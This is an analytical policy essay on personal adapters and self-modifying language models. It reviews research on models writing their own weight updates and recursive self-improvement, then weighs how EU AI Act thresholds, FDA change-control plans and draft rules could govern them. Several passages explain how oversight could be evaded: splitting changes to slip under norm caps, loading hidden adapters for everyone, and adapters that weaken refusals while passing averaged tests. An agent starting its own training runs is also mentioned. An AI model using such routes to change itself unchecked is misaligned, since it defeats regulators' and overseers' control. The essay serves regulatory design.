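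Baseten estimates that the number of directions the total change covers (its rank) grows roughly in proportion to the number of merges, as long as the updates keep pointing in different directions. This condition is too weak, because if every update adds to the same output direction, the sum has rank 1 however much the input directions vary.

### Models that help write their own updates

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, the best-known system of this kind. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. A training program fits a LoRA adapter to the passage and the list, and the adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The lists that led to the best answers become training examples, so the model learns to write more useful training data.

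The test used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model scored 32.7 percent with no adapter and 33.5 percent with an adapter trained on the passage alone. Adding implications the model had written from the passage to the training text raised the score to 39.7 percent, and two rounds of learning to write them raised it to 47.0 percent. With implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model, the score was 46.3 percent.

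In another test, on visual puzzles, a Llama model with 1 billion weights chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 percent of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20 percent. There were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked them because a hand-tuned procedure could solve them.

SEAL discards each adapter after testing it, so the adapters do not accumulate during these rounds. Only the model's skill at writing training data lasts. People must also supply questions and answers for every passage. Testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 50 passages with five lists each takes two to three hours if the tests run one after another.

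Other systems also generate an adapter directly from text, as Google's hypernetwork does from a user's writing samples. Text-to-LoRA uses a description of a task. Doc-to-LoRA uses a document, and the adapter is meant to make the model answer as if the document were in its prompt. In *SHINE* (2026), the base model reads the text with an extra adapter attached, and a second network turns the base model's activations into a LoRA. The developers first train the second network to make adapters that let the model reconstruct a text, then ones that let it answer questions. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates all of an adapter's matrices together, while Doc-to-LoRA handles each layer separately.

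*LatentSkill* points out that Text-to-LoRA doesn't model how the adapted layers affect one another, and that another design, Generative Adapter, becomes resource-intensive when it has to cover more kinds of matrices. If developers train an adapter generator once and then leave it unchanged, it doesn't get better at producing adapters, however many it produces. But a generator can still be part of a loop, as in *vSFT* (2026), which uses one to let an agent update its weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's written feedback.

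The system in Zhang and Li's *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) comes closest to the critics' argument. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, tools to inspect its own weights and its answers to math problems. In each generation, the model wrote eight edits, each in a separate session and as a short program that used no gradient training. The software rejected any edit above rank 64 or larger than 10 percent of the matrix's norm. It tested the rest on 500 problems that the model couldn't see, and merged the best edit if it raised the model's score at all. The merged model then wrote the next edits.

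Four edits passed in five generations. The caps applied to each edit separately, so together the four could have reached rank 256 and changed a matrix by up to 46 percent of its original norm (1.1⁴ − 1 = 0.46). People designed the loop, but the model wrote the edits and a program selected which to keep. An exemption for updates whose content people choose would therefore not cover these edits.

### From one user's adapter to everyone

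A series of updates for one user affects the public much more if the provider reuses the results. The provider can do this in several ways, each of which stops being per-user at a different step.

| Route | What the provider does | When it stops being per-user |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Loads one user's adapter for other people | At the first request from somebody else |
| Averaging | Combines many users' adapters into one | When the server first answers someone with the combined adapter |
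| Merging | Adds users' updates to the shared weights | When traffic moves to the merged weights |
| Training on outputs | Trains the next base model on text from adapted models | When that text enters the shared training data |

Sharing is the hardest to detect from the files because it changes none of them. An inspector would need the server's records of which adapter it loaded for each user.

Averaging users' adapters keeps the changes common to all of them at full strength but loses most of what is personal. In an average of 1,000 adapters, a change that appears in only one shrinks to a thousandth of its strength. If per-user training made every model slightly more inclined to agree with its user, the average would preserve that side effect.

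The provider also has to average the products BA rather than average A and B separately. Suppose A and B are single numbers, both 1 for one user and both −1 for another. Each product is 1, so the average product is 1. But averaging A and B separately gives 0 for both, and their product is 0. The average product of 1,000 rank-8 adapters can have full rank, so the provider then has to merge it into the base model or compress it.

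In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied how to combine adapters that a hypernetwork had generated from documents. These adapters had much more in common with one another than adapters trained separately on each document, which pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Combining the hypernetwork's intermediate results worked better than combining the finished adapters, and the combined adapter kept a fixed rank. A provider could use a similar method to combine many users' generated adapters into one for everybody.

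Baseten's design involves merging from the start, since one user's interactions change the weights that serve the next user. To remove one user's influence, the provider would have to subtract that user's updates, even though it may have trained later updates on top of them.

Training on outputs leaves the fewest traces. Even if the provider deleted every personal adapter after collecting the text, the text would still influence the next base model. Zweiger and colleagues propose training a dedicated version of SEAL to write new pretraining text for future models, which would make this route deliberate, though they don't suggest using personal adapters. But the next base model is plainly a new model, so a regulator that tests base models before release would have a chance to examine it. The regulator wouldn't have that chance if the provider merged updates into a deployed model every few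 seconds.

### Forgetting and leveling off

Each new update can damage what the model learned from earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues applied SEAL's updates one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, tried to prevent this by rewarding a model for remembering. For each passage, their model, also a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, chooses up to ten of its 28 layers for a training program to update. The updated model then chooses the layers for the next passage. After 100 passages, the model answered 20.5 percent of questions about earlier passages correctly, compared with 1.3 percent for SEAL's method in the same test. But the original model scored 28.2 percent without having seen the passages, so the updates made the model worse on this material. Letting the model choose its layers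 hardly helped, since always updating the last ten gave 20.1 percent.

Forgetting may be less of an obstacle with better methods and larger models. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing real data from earlier tasks into training reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) describes a method in which the model generates new inputs from a few saved examples and records its answers to them before an update. The method then weakens the parts of the update that conflict with those answers. In tests on five models, it consistently reduced forgetting more than existing methods did. Within one model family, it recovered a larger share of the lost performance in larger models.

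Even without forgetting, the gains can level off. SEAL's training added little after the first two rounds. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gave a model more control by letting it write the instructions for producing its training data and choose the training settings. The paper also tested showing the model a record of its best and worst past attempts. The table gives percent accuracy on SQuAD questions after each round of training the model on its own most successful attempts.

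| Source of the instructions | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 26.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| The model, with a record of past attempts | 4.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| The best human-written instructions | 50.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 40.7 |

With the record, the model recovered from a very poor start, but it never matched the best human instructions, and its results declined after the second round. By then it had nearly stopped trying different instructions. The average similarity between the five sets it wrote in each round rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Results with the human instructions also got worse every round. The researchers suspect that the model learned to write shorter, safer paraphrases that left out facts. They had also removed the original passage from the training data. SEAL includes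 that passage, so the decline might be smaller under its own procedure.

A series of gains can continue forever and still add up to a small total. If the first update adds 1.2 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2.4 points.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a self-modifying system keeps certain general guarantees about learning from data only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity (roughly, how many different patterns a model can fit) of every model it could become. Merging adapters never adds weights, so a model that only merges them meets this condition. But with billions of weights, the limit is so high that the guarantee is useless with any realistic amount of data, as it was for the rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters.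 The paper proposes accepting a change only if it keeps capacity under a much tighter cap and improves results on separate data by a set margin, which Zhang and Li's test did not require.

### What would show compounding improvement

Improvement compounds if each update makes the model better at producing the next one. A rising score isn't enough to show this, because an unchanged model could also write a series of useful updates. A better test would compare two runs with the same number of updates and amount of computing, one where the updated model writes each new update and one where the original model writes them all. If the first run scored higher on new problems and its lead kept growing, the improvement would be compounding.

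Zhang and Li report no comparison of this kind. Their accepted edits raised accuracy by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points, and the fifth generation added nothing. These figures are probably too high, since the software chose the best of eight edits on the same 500 problems each time. If the edits only changed a few answers at random, and each had an even chance of beating the current model, at least one of the eight would beat it 99.6 percent of the time. On 500 separate problems, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The paper gives no margin of error for this gain.

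Fan and colleagues got a larger gain, 6.6 points, from a model that rewrote its own weights. Much of the gain came from an edit that let more answers finish before reaching the length limit. But every session started from the original weights, so improvements couldn't build on one another, although later sessions happened to find better edits.

The best evidence for compounding comes from Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. They had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model plan how to divide research tasks among copies of itself, carry them out, and judge the results. They trained a rank-64 adapter on the attempts the model rated highest, then repeated the process with the adapted model. They used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the versions on three held-out tasks.

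After one cycle, the model beat the original in 53.9 percent of judgments. After two, it beat the one-cycle version in 60.8 percent and the original in 69.9 percent, so the second cycle helped more than the first. The model also got better at improving itself, even though the training covered only the tasks. Its judgments agreed with the outside models' judgments 73 percent of the time at first, 91 percent after one cycle and 93 percent after two. In a separate test of planning, the original model carried out plans from both the original and trained versions, and the trained version's plans won 64 percent of the comparisons.

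That last result is evidence that an update can make a model better at producing the next one. But two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would keep growing, and three tasks are a narrow test. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, rose from 28.8 to 31.7 percent, while the score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 37.3 to 35.2 percent. None of these experiments showed gains that kept growing beyond two cycles.

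### What personal adapters are trained to do

Most personalization has a target that limits how far it can go. An adapter trained on a user's emails is meant to make the model write like that user, and once it does, more training on the same kind of data changes little. If an assistant's own drafts become training data, the assistant does help produce its next adapter. But this is more likely to reinforce the model's habits than to make it better at AI research, because nothing in the process tests for that ability.

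The exception is a user whose work is AI research. An AI company could train an adapter for each of its engineers on that engineer's code and experiment records. If those adapters helped the model design a better successor, and the company then adapted the successor in the same way, the process would be recursive self-improvement in the usual sense. This would be true even if every adapter stayed small, unmerged and assigned to one engineer.

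## How existing rules on modification would treat adapters

Regulators have ways to decide when a changed AI system needs another review. The European Commission considers how much computing power the change used. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get approval for planned changes in advance, and the EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. None of these rules bans self-modification, but someone drafting a ban could borrow from them.

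### A threshold based on training compute

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Other companies may take on these duties by modifying the model, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models). The Commission's practical test is whether the change used more than a third of the compute, measured in arithmetic operations, that was used to train the original model.

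A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

The Commission treats anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. Under the guidelines, a company that trains adapters for its own model therefore never creates a new model, however much computing it uses. It still has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

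It is less clear who modifies the model when a customer supplies the data and a fine-tuning service runs the training. The Commission would decide case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually only has to document the change, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

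### Five million adapters

Consider a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula in the guidelines' annex, its training took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. The same formula gives 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations for an adapter trained on a million tokens from one user. The real figure may be as low as 3 × 10¹⁶, since the frozen weights need no corrections. At most, then, one adapter uses a five-millionth of the threshold. To reach it alone, a user would have to supply at least 5 trillion tokens.

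Together, between five and eight million such adapters would reach the threshold. A service with 100,000 users that retrained every adapter weekly would reach it in about 12 to 18 months. If the company couldn't estimate the original training compute, the fallback threshold would apply, and about 0.7 to 1.1 million adapters would be enough.

The guidelines don't address whether to add separate modifications together. The closest rule is in the annex, which says that a company creating a model by merging or averaging weights must count the computing used to train all of them toward the new model's cumulative total. This would cover a million users' adapters if they were merged into one model, but not if they stayed separate. Each user's answers come from a model with only one adapter, which is a good reason not to add up separate adapters, but it doesn't apply if they all contain the same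 change.

A bigger problem with borrowing this test is that a small amount of training can matter a great deal. Morris and colleagues' 13-number adapter needed only about 90,000 answers to grade-school math problems. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is 90 million tokens, while the threshold in the example above is 5 trillion. Rao and colleagues changed a model's general behavior by training it on 6,000 pieces of financial advice.

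The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. Because the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion", the Commission could in principle find a much smaller change significant. But the guidelines explicitly allow exceptions to the compute test for whether a model is general-purpose, and they mention none for the one-third test. A Commission question-and-answer page presents the figure more like a firm threshold, so companies whose changes fall below it will probably assume they have no new duties.

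This threshold is reasonable for a rule about who has to document a model. In a self-modification ban, it would exempt practically every adapter, including harmful ones. It would also be hard to apply to adapters that a hypernetwork generates, since these need almost no training for each user.

### Approval before the change

A company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, US law has let companies include a "predetermined change control plan" in an application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what to put in a plan for AI devices. The agency reissued this guidance on August 18, 2025 (Yoo, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). FDA officials said in a webinar,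 *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional.

The plan describes each change, explains how the company will make and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The company sets the pass marks in advance, keeps the test data away from the people developing the model, and does not install a change that fails.

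The plan must also specify whether software will make each change automatically or a person will be involved, and whether the change will be global (the same on every device) or local. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the August version still covers all of these kinds of change and that local changes can be specific to one patient. In these terms, an adapter that a program retrains every night for one user is an automatic local change. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests setting limits on how far the updates can go. For local changes, the company should explain which local conditions justify them.

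In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings to work better for certain patients at particular sites. If the new version passes the tests in the plan, the company can install it at those sites. But if the company has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, it must apply again, even though the FDA had approved that kind of change.

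In another example, a company makes software that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The company retrains the software to improve detection and finds that it can now also predict instability. The plan doesn't cover prediction, so the company needs a new authorization to offer it. A ban could treat adapters the same way, exempting the improvement the provider planned but not a new ability that appeared during training.

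The FDA also expects the company to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan allows accuracy to fall by one percentage point with each update. If the company compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points. Also comparing each version with the original limits the total loss to one point. The company must also assess the combined effect of all its planned changes. The Commission's guidelines leave the question of combined effects open for separate adapters.

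The AI Act uses a similar approach for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan (European Commission, *AI Act*). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how the Act treats changes to these systems. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance in the original assessment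 and the technical documentation.

Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool with a separate adapter for each employer, retrained monthly on that employer's decisions. In the original assessment, the vendor could describe this training and promise that the tool's error rates for men and women will never differ by more than two percentage points. A new adapter within that limit would need no further assessment, but one that widened the gap to five points probably would. If an employer trained an adapter that the vendor hadn't planned for, and the change was substantial, the employer would become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties.

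Schnurr points out that vendors can choose how broadly to describe future changes in the original assessment. A very broad description would let a vendor avoid repeated assessments but would give the assessor little information. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes is a sensible answer to this problem.

Whoever approves one system's updates can also miss their effects on other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk, and another uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm. A planned update makes the first system more accurate. The second system now receives estimates that differ from those it was tested on, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it. An adapter could have the same effect if other software relies on the adapted model's answers.

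The AI Act's high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2, 2027 for systems classified by use, such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In June 2026, Schnurr was still waiting for Commission guidelines on substantial modification.

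Advance approval suits adapters better than a compute threshold does, because approval depends on the effects of a change. But it works best for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a patient alarm, where a hospital can measure how often the alarm misses an unstable patient. A general assistant has no such single measure, and Schnurr notes that general systems usually lack an original assessment to compare changes with. A ban that required approval before deployment would create that assessment.

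### Three draft rules

A self-modification ban could deal with adapters in one of three ways. The wording below is illustrative, and the numbers are placeholders.

This wording would count every adapter as a modification: "A person modifies an AI model by changing, adding or removing any trained or generated parameters that the deployed system uses to produce its outputs. No person may operate a modified model without the regulator's approval."

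**Exempt every adapter.** "Loading parameters that a provider stores separately from a model's approved weights does not modify the model."

**Exempt adapters that meet conditions.** "Loading an adapter made from one user's data, for that user only, does not modify the model if:

1. the adapter's change to each weight matrix has a norm of at most 1 percent of that matrix's norm;
2. the adapted model's outputs on the regulator's test prompts stay within a set distance of the approved model's;
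3. a random sample of the provider's adapters passes the regulator's behavioral tests;
4. the provider does not merge the adapter into any weights;
5. the provider stops using the adapter 90 days after it last met condition 2, unless it passes again;
6. a named person has approved the training procedure, and the model cannot start or alter a training run; and
7. the provider records which adapter it used for each answer."

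The first draft uses the parameter test, and the second uses the base-file test. The third starts from the parameter test and adds a safe harbor, so it depends on how well the seven conditions work.

### Limits on the adapter and its effects

A norm cap is easy to apply, since an inspector can calculate the norm from A and B in a fraction of a second, but no single figure separates harmless adapters from harmful ones. Abacus.AI's merged adapter made the model better at coding while changing the weights it covered by about 0.003 percent. A cap of 1 percent would allow a change hundreds of times larger, while a cap low enough to stop such an adapter might also rule out ordinary personalization. The cap is most useful for catching gross errors, such as a failed training run. It should apply to the sum of all the adapters loaded for a user, so that a provider can't evade it by splitting a large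 change into several small ones.

Measuring the change in outputs is more informative, but an average can be badly misleading. The usual measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. Suppose an adapter changes only the first token of a reply to a dangerous request. The base model begins a refusal with probability 0.99 and an answer with probability 0.01, and the adapter makes both 0.5. The divergence at that token is

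0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64.

If the test covers 1,000 tokens and the other 999 don't change, the average is about 0.0006. A second adapter affects only style, turning a 60–40 preference between two equally harmless words into a 40–60 preference at every token. Its average divergence is about 0.08, more than 100 times as high. A limit on the average would therefore reject the style adapter long before it rejected the one that undermined refusals.

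The regulator could avoid this by setting separate limits for different kinds of prompts. The limit could be loose for emails and product reviews, where the user wants the model to change, and strict for dangerous requests, medical questions and false beliefs stated by the user. For the strict group, measuring how often the model gives an unacceptable answer would be better than measuring how far its probabilities moved. Separate limits would resemble the pass marks in an FDA plan, which can require one measure to improve while another stays within a fixed margin of the original.

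The computing required would not be a serious obstacle to testing every adapter this way. With 400 answers of 300 tokens each, the test takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations on the 8-billion-weight model, around 4 percent of the computing needed to train the adapter on a million tokens. Grading the answers would be harder than generating them.

Condition 3 would catch problems that a short automated test misses, because assessors could spend much longer on each adapter in the sample. They could also average the sampled adapters' updates, load the average and test it for a change the provider had put into every adapter.

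### Limits on how the provider uses adapters

A ban on merging keeps adapters easy to remove and stops users' updates from building up in the shared weights. It mainly burdens customers with their own servers, who might want to merge an adapter to make the model faster. They could still apply for ordinary approval. But the ban wouldn't stop a provider from loading one adapter for everyone, so the draft limits each adapter to the user whose data produced it.

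If every adapter had to be retrained every 90 days, a service with ten million users would use roughly two to three times as much computing each year as it took to train the base model. Repeating the automated test would take far less computing, and it would address the actual problem, which is that an old test result may no longer describe what the user gets. An adapter can stay the same while the provider changes the standing instructions or connects the model to a payment system. Any major change of that kind should trigger a new test, even if the 90 days have not run out. Expiry would make little difference to a service that replaces and tests its adapters every week.

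Requiring a person to approve each adapter would be impractical at scale, so the draft requires approval of the procedure instead, similar to the FDA's approach to automatic changes. The approval should cover a particular version of the training program, its settings, and the types of data it may use. Changing the learning rate or the source of data would then require new approval. The second half of the condition matters at least as much, because approving the procedure achieves little if an agent can start its own training runs.

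Logs make it possible to investigate when something goes wrong, though they don't make an adapter safer. An entry needs only the time, a request number, the hash of the base file and the hash of the adapter, which take about 100 bytes. Ten million users who each send 50 requests a day would generate 50 gigabytes of logs a day, which is cheap to store. But even without the text of any conversation, the log shows when each person used the service, so the rule should limit how long the provider keeps it and who can see it.

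### What an inspector could verify

The hash of the base file is the same whichever adapter the server loads, so it can't show which one a user got. A snapshot of the server's memory might show 50 adapters ready for use, but not which of them helped produce a particular answer.

The inspector could start by asking the provider for the hashes of all its adapters. For a million adapters, the list is 32 megabytes. Once the provider has submitted it, the inspector picks a random sample and asks for those files. The provider can't substitute better-behaved adapters, because their hashes wouldn't match. The inspector can check the norms directly and run the behavioral tests. Every hash in the usage log should also appear on the list.

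The server could still have used one adapter and logged another. To check, the inspector could take an answer from the service and calculate how probable its text is under the logged adapter. Suppose the server used a different adapter, and the two differ by an average KL divergence of 0.05 per token. Over a 200-token answer, the difference adds up to 10, so the text would typically be about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the adapter that produced it as under the logged one. If the two adapters differed by only 0.001 per token, the inspector would need about 10,000 tokens for equally strong evidence. The check requires the full prompt and the settings the server used to choose words.

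Inspectors could avoid reading real users' conversations by opening their own ordinary accounts. An account with no history should have no personal adapter, so its answers should come from the approved model alone. The inspectors could run that model on their own computers, with the same instructions, and compare the answers. If they consistently differed, the provider might be loading a hidden adapter for everyone. This test would be hard to evade as long as the provider couldn't tell the inspectors' accounts from those of other new users.

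Some processors can sign a record of the software they started, which could provide stronger evidence. If the approved serving software writes each adapter's hash to the log before using the adapter, the provider could falsify an entry only by changing the software, which would show up in the signed record, or by breaking the hardware's protection. Cryptographic proofs like those of Shang and colleagues could confirm that an adapter meets the norm cap, but not that the server had used it.

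Inspectors would have more trouble with the rest of condition 6. They can check that a named person signed off on the training program, and that the model's account has no permission to start a training run. They can't easily tell whether that person understood the program, or whether an agent has found another way to start a run. For adapters that never leave a user's phone, the regulator could test only the software that makes them, using invented users.

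### What each rule would cost

| | Provider | Users | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every adapter | Needs approval for each adapter, or stops offering them | Most lose adapters but can keep text memory | Little risk from adapters, though text memory can also change behavior |
| Exempt every adapter | Almost no cost | Keep adapters, with no outside check | Exposed to untested changes, including one that the provider makes for everyone |
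| Exempt on conditions | Pays for tests, records and inspections | Most keep adapters, and some lose them after a failed test | Some faults still get through |

If every retrained adapter counted as a modification, a service that retrained ten million of them weekly would need more than 500 million approvals a year. No regulator could provide that many, so the rule would in effect ban personal adapters, while the shared model could still change whenever the regulator approved a new version. A business with a single adapter for its customer-service chatbot could comply much more easily, because it might need only a few approvals a year.

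Exempting every adapter would be unfair to some providers, though it would take little effort. Suppose two companies want to make the same change to their models. One retrains the weights and waits for approval, while the other puts the change in an adapter, loads it for every user and releases it the same day. Companies would soon learn to use adapters for such changes, and the approval process would apply mainly to those that still retrained their weights.

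If a regulator imposed conditions on adapters, the largest costs would be for staff and software rather than computing. Large providers could spread these costs over millions of users, but a startup with 200 users couldn't. The startup would also gain nothing from testing only a sample of its adapters, because it would have to test all of them to learn much. The regulator could help by publishing a standard set of tests and approving common training programs once for everyone who uses them.

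People with unusual preferences benefit most from personalization, but their adapters are also the most likely to exceed the limits. Inspections carry a privacy risk because an adapter can contain names, numbers and other parts of the user's history, so the inspector should run the tests on the provider's machines where possible and take away only the results. People who train adapters on their own phones would have no provider to keep the records, and a rule that made no allowance for them would push them toward services that store their data on servers.
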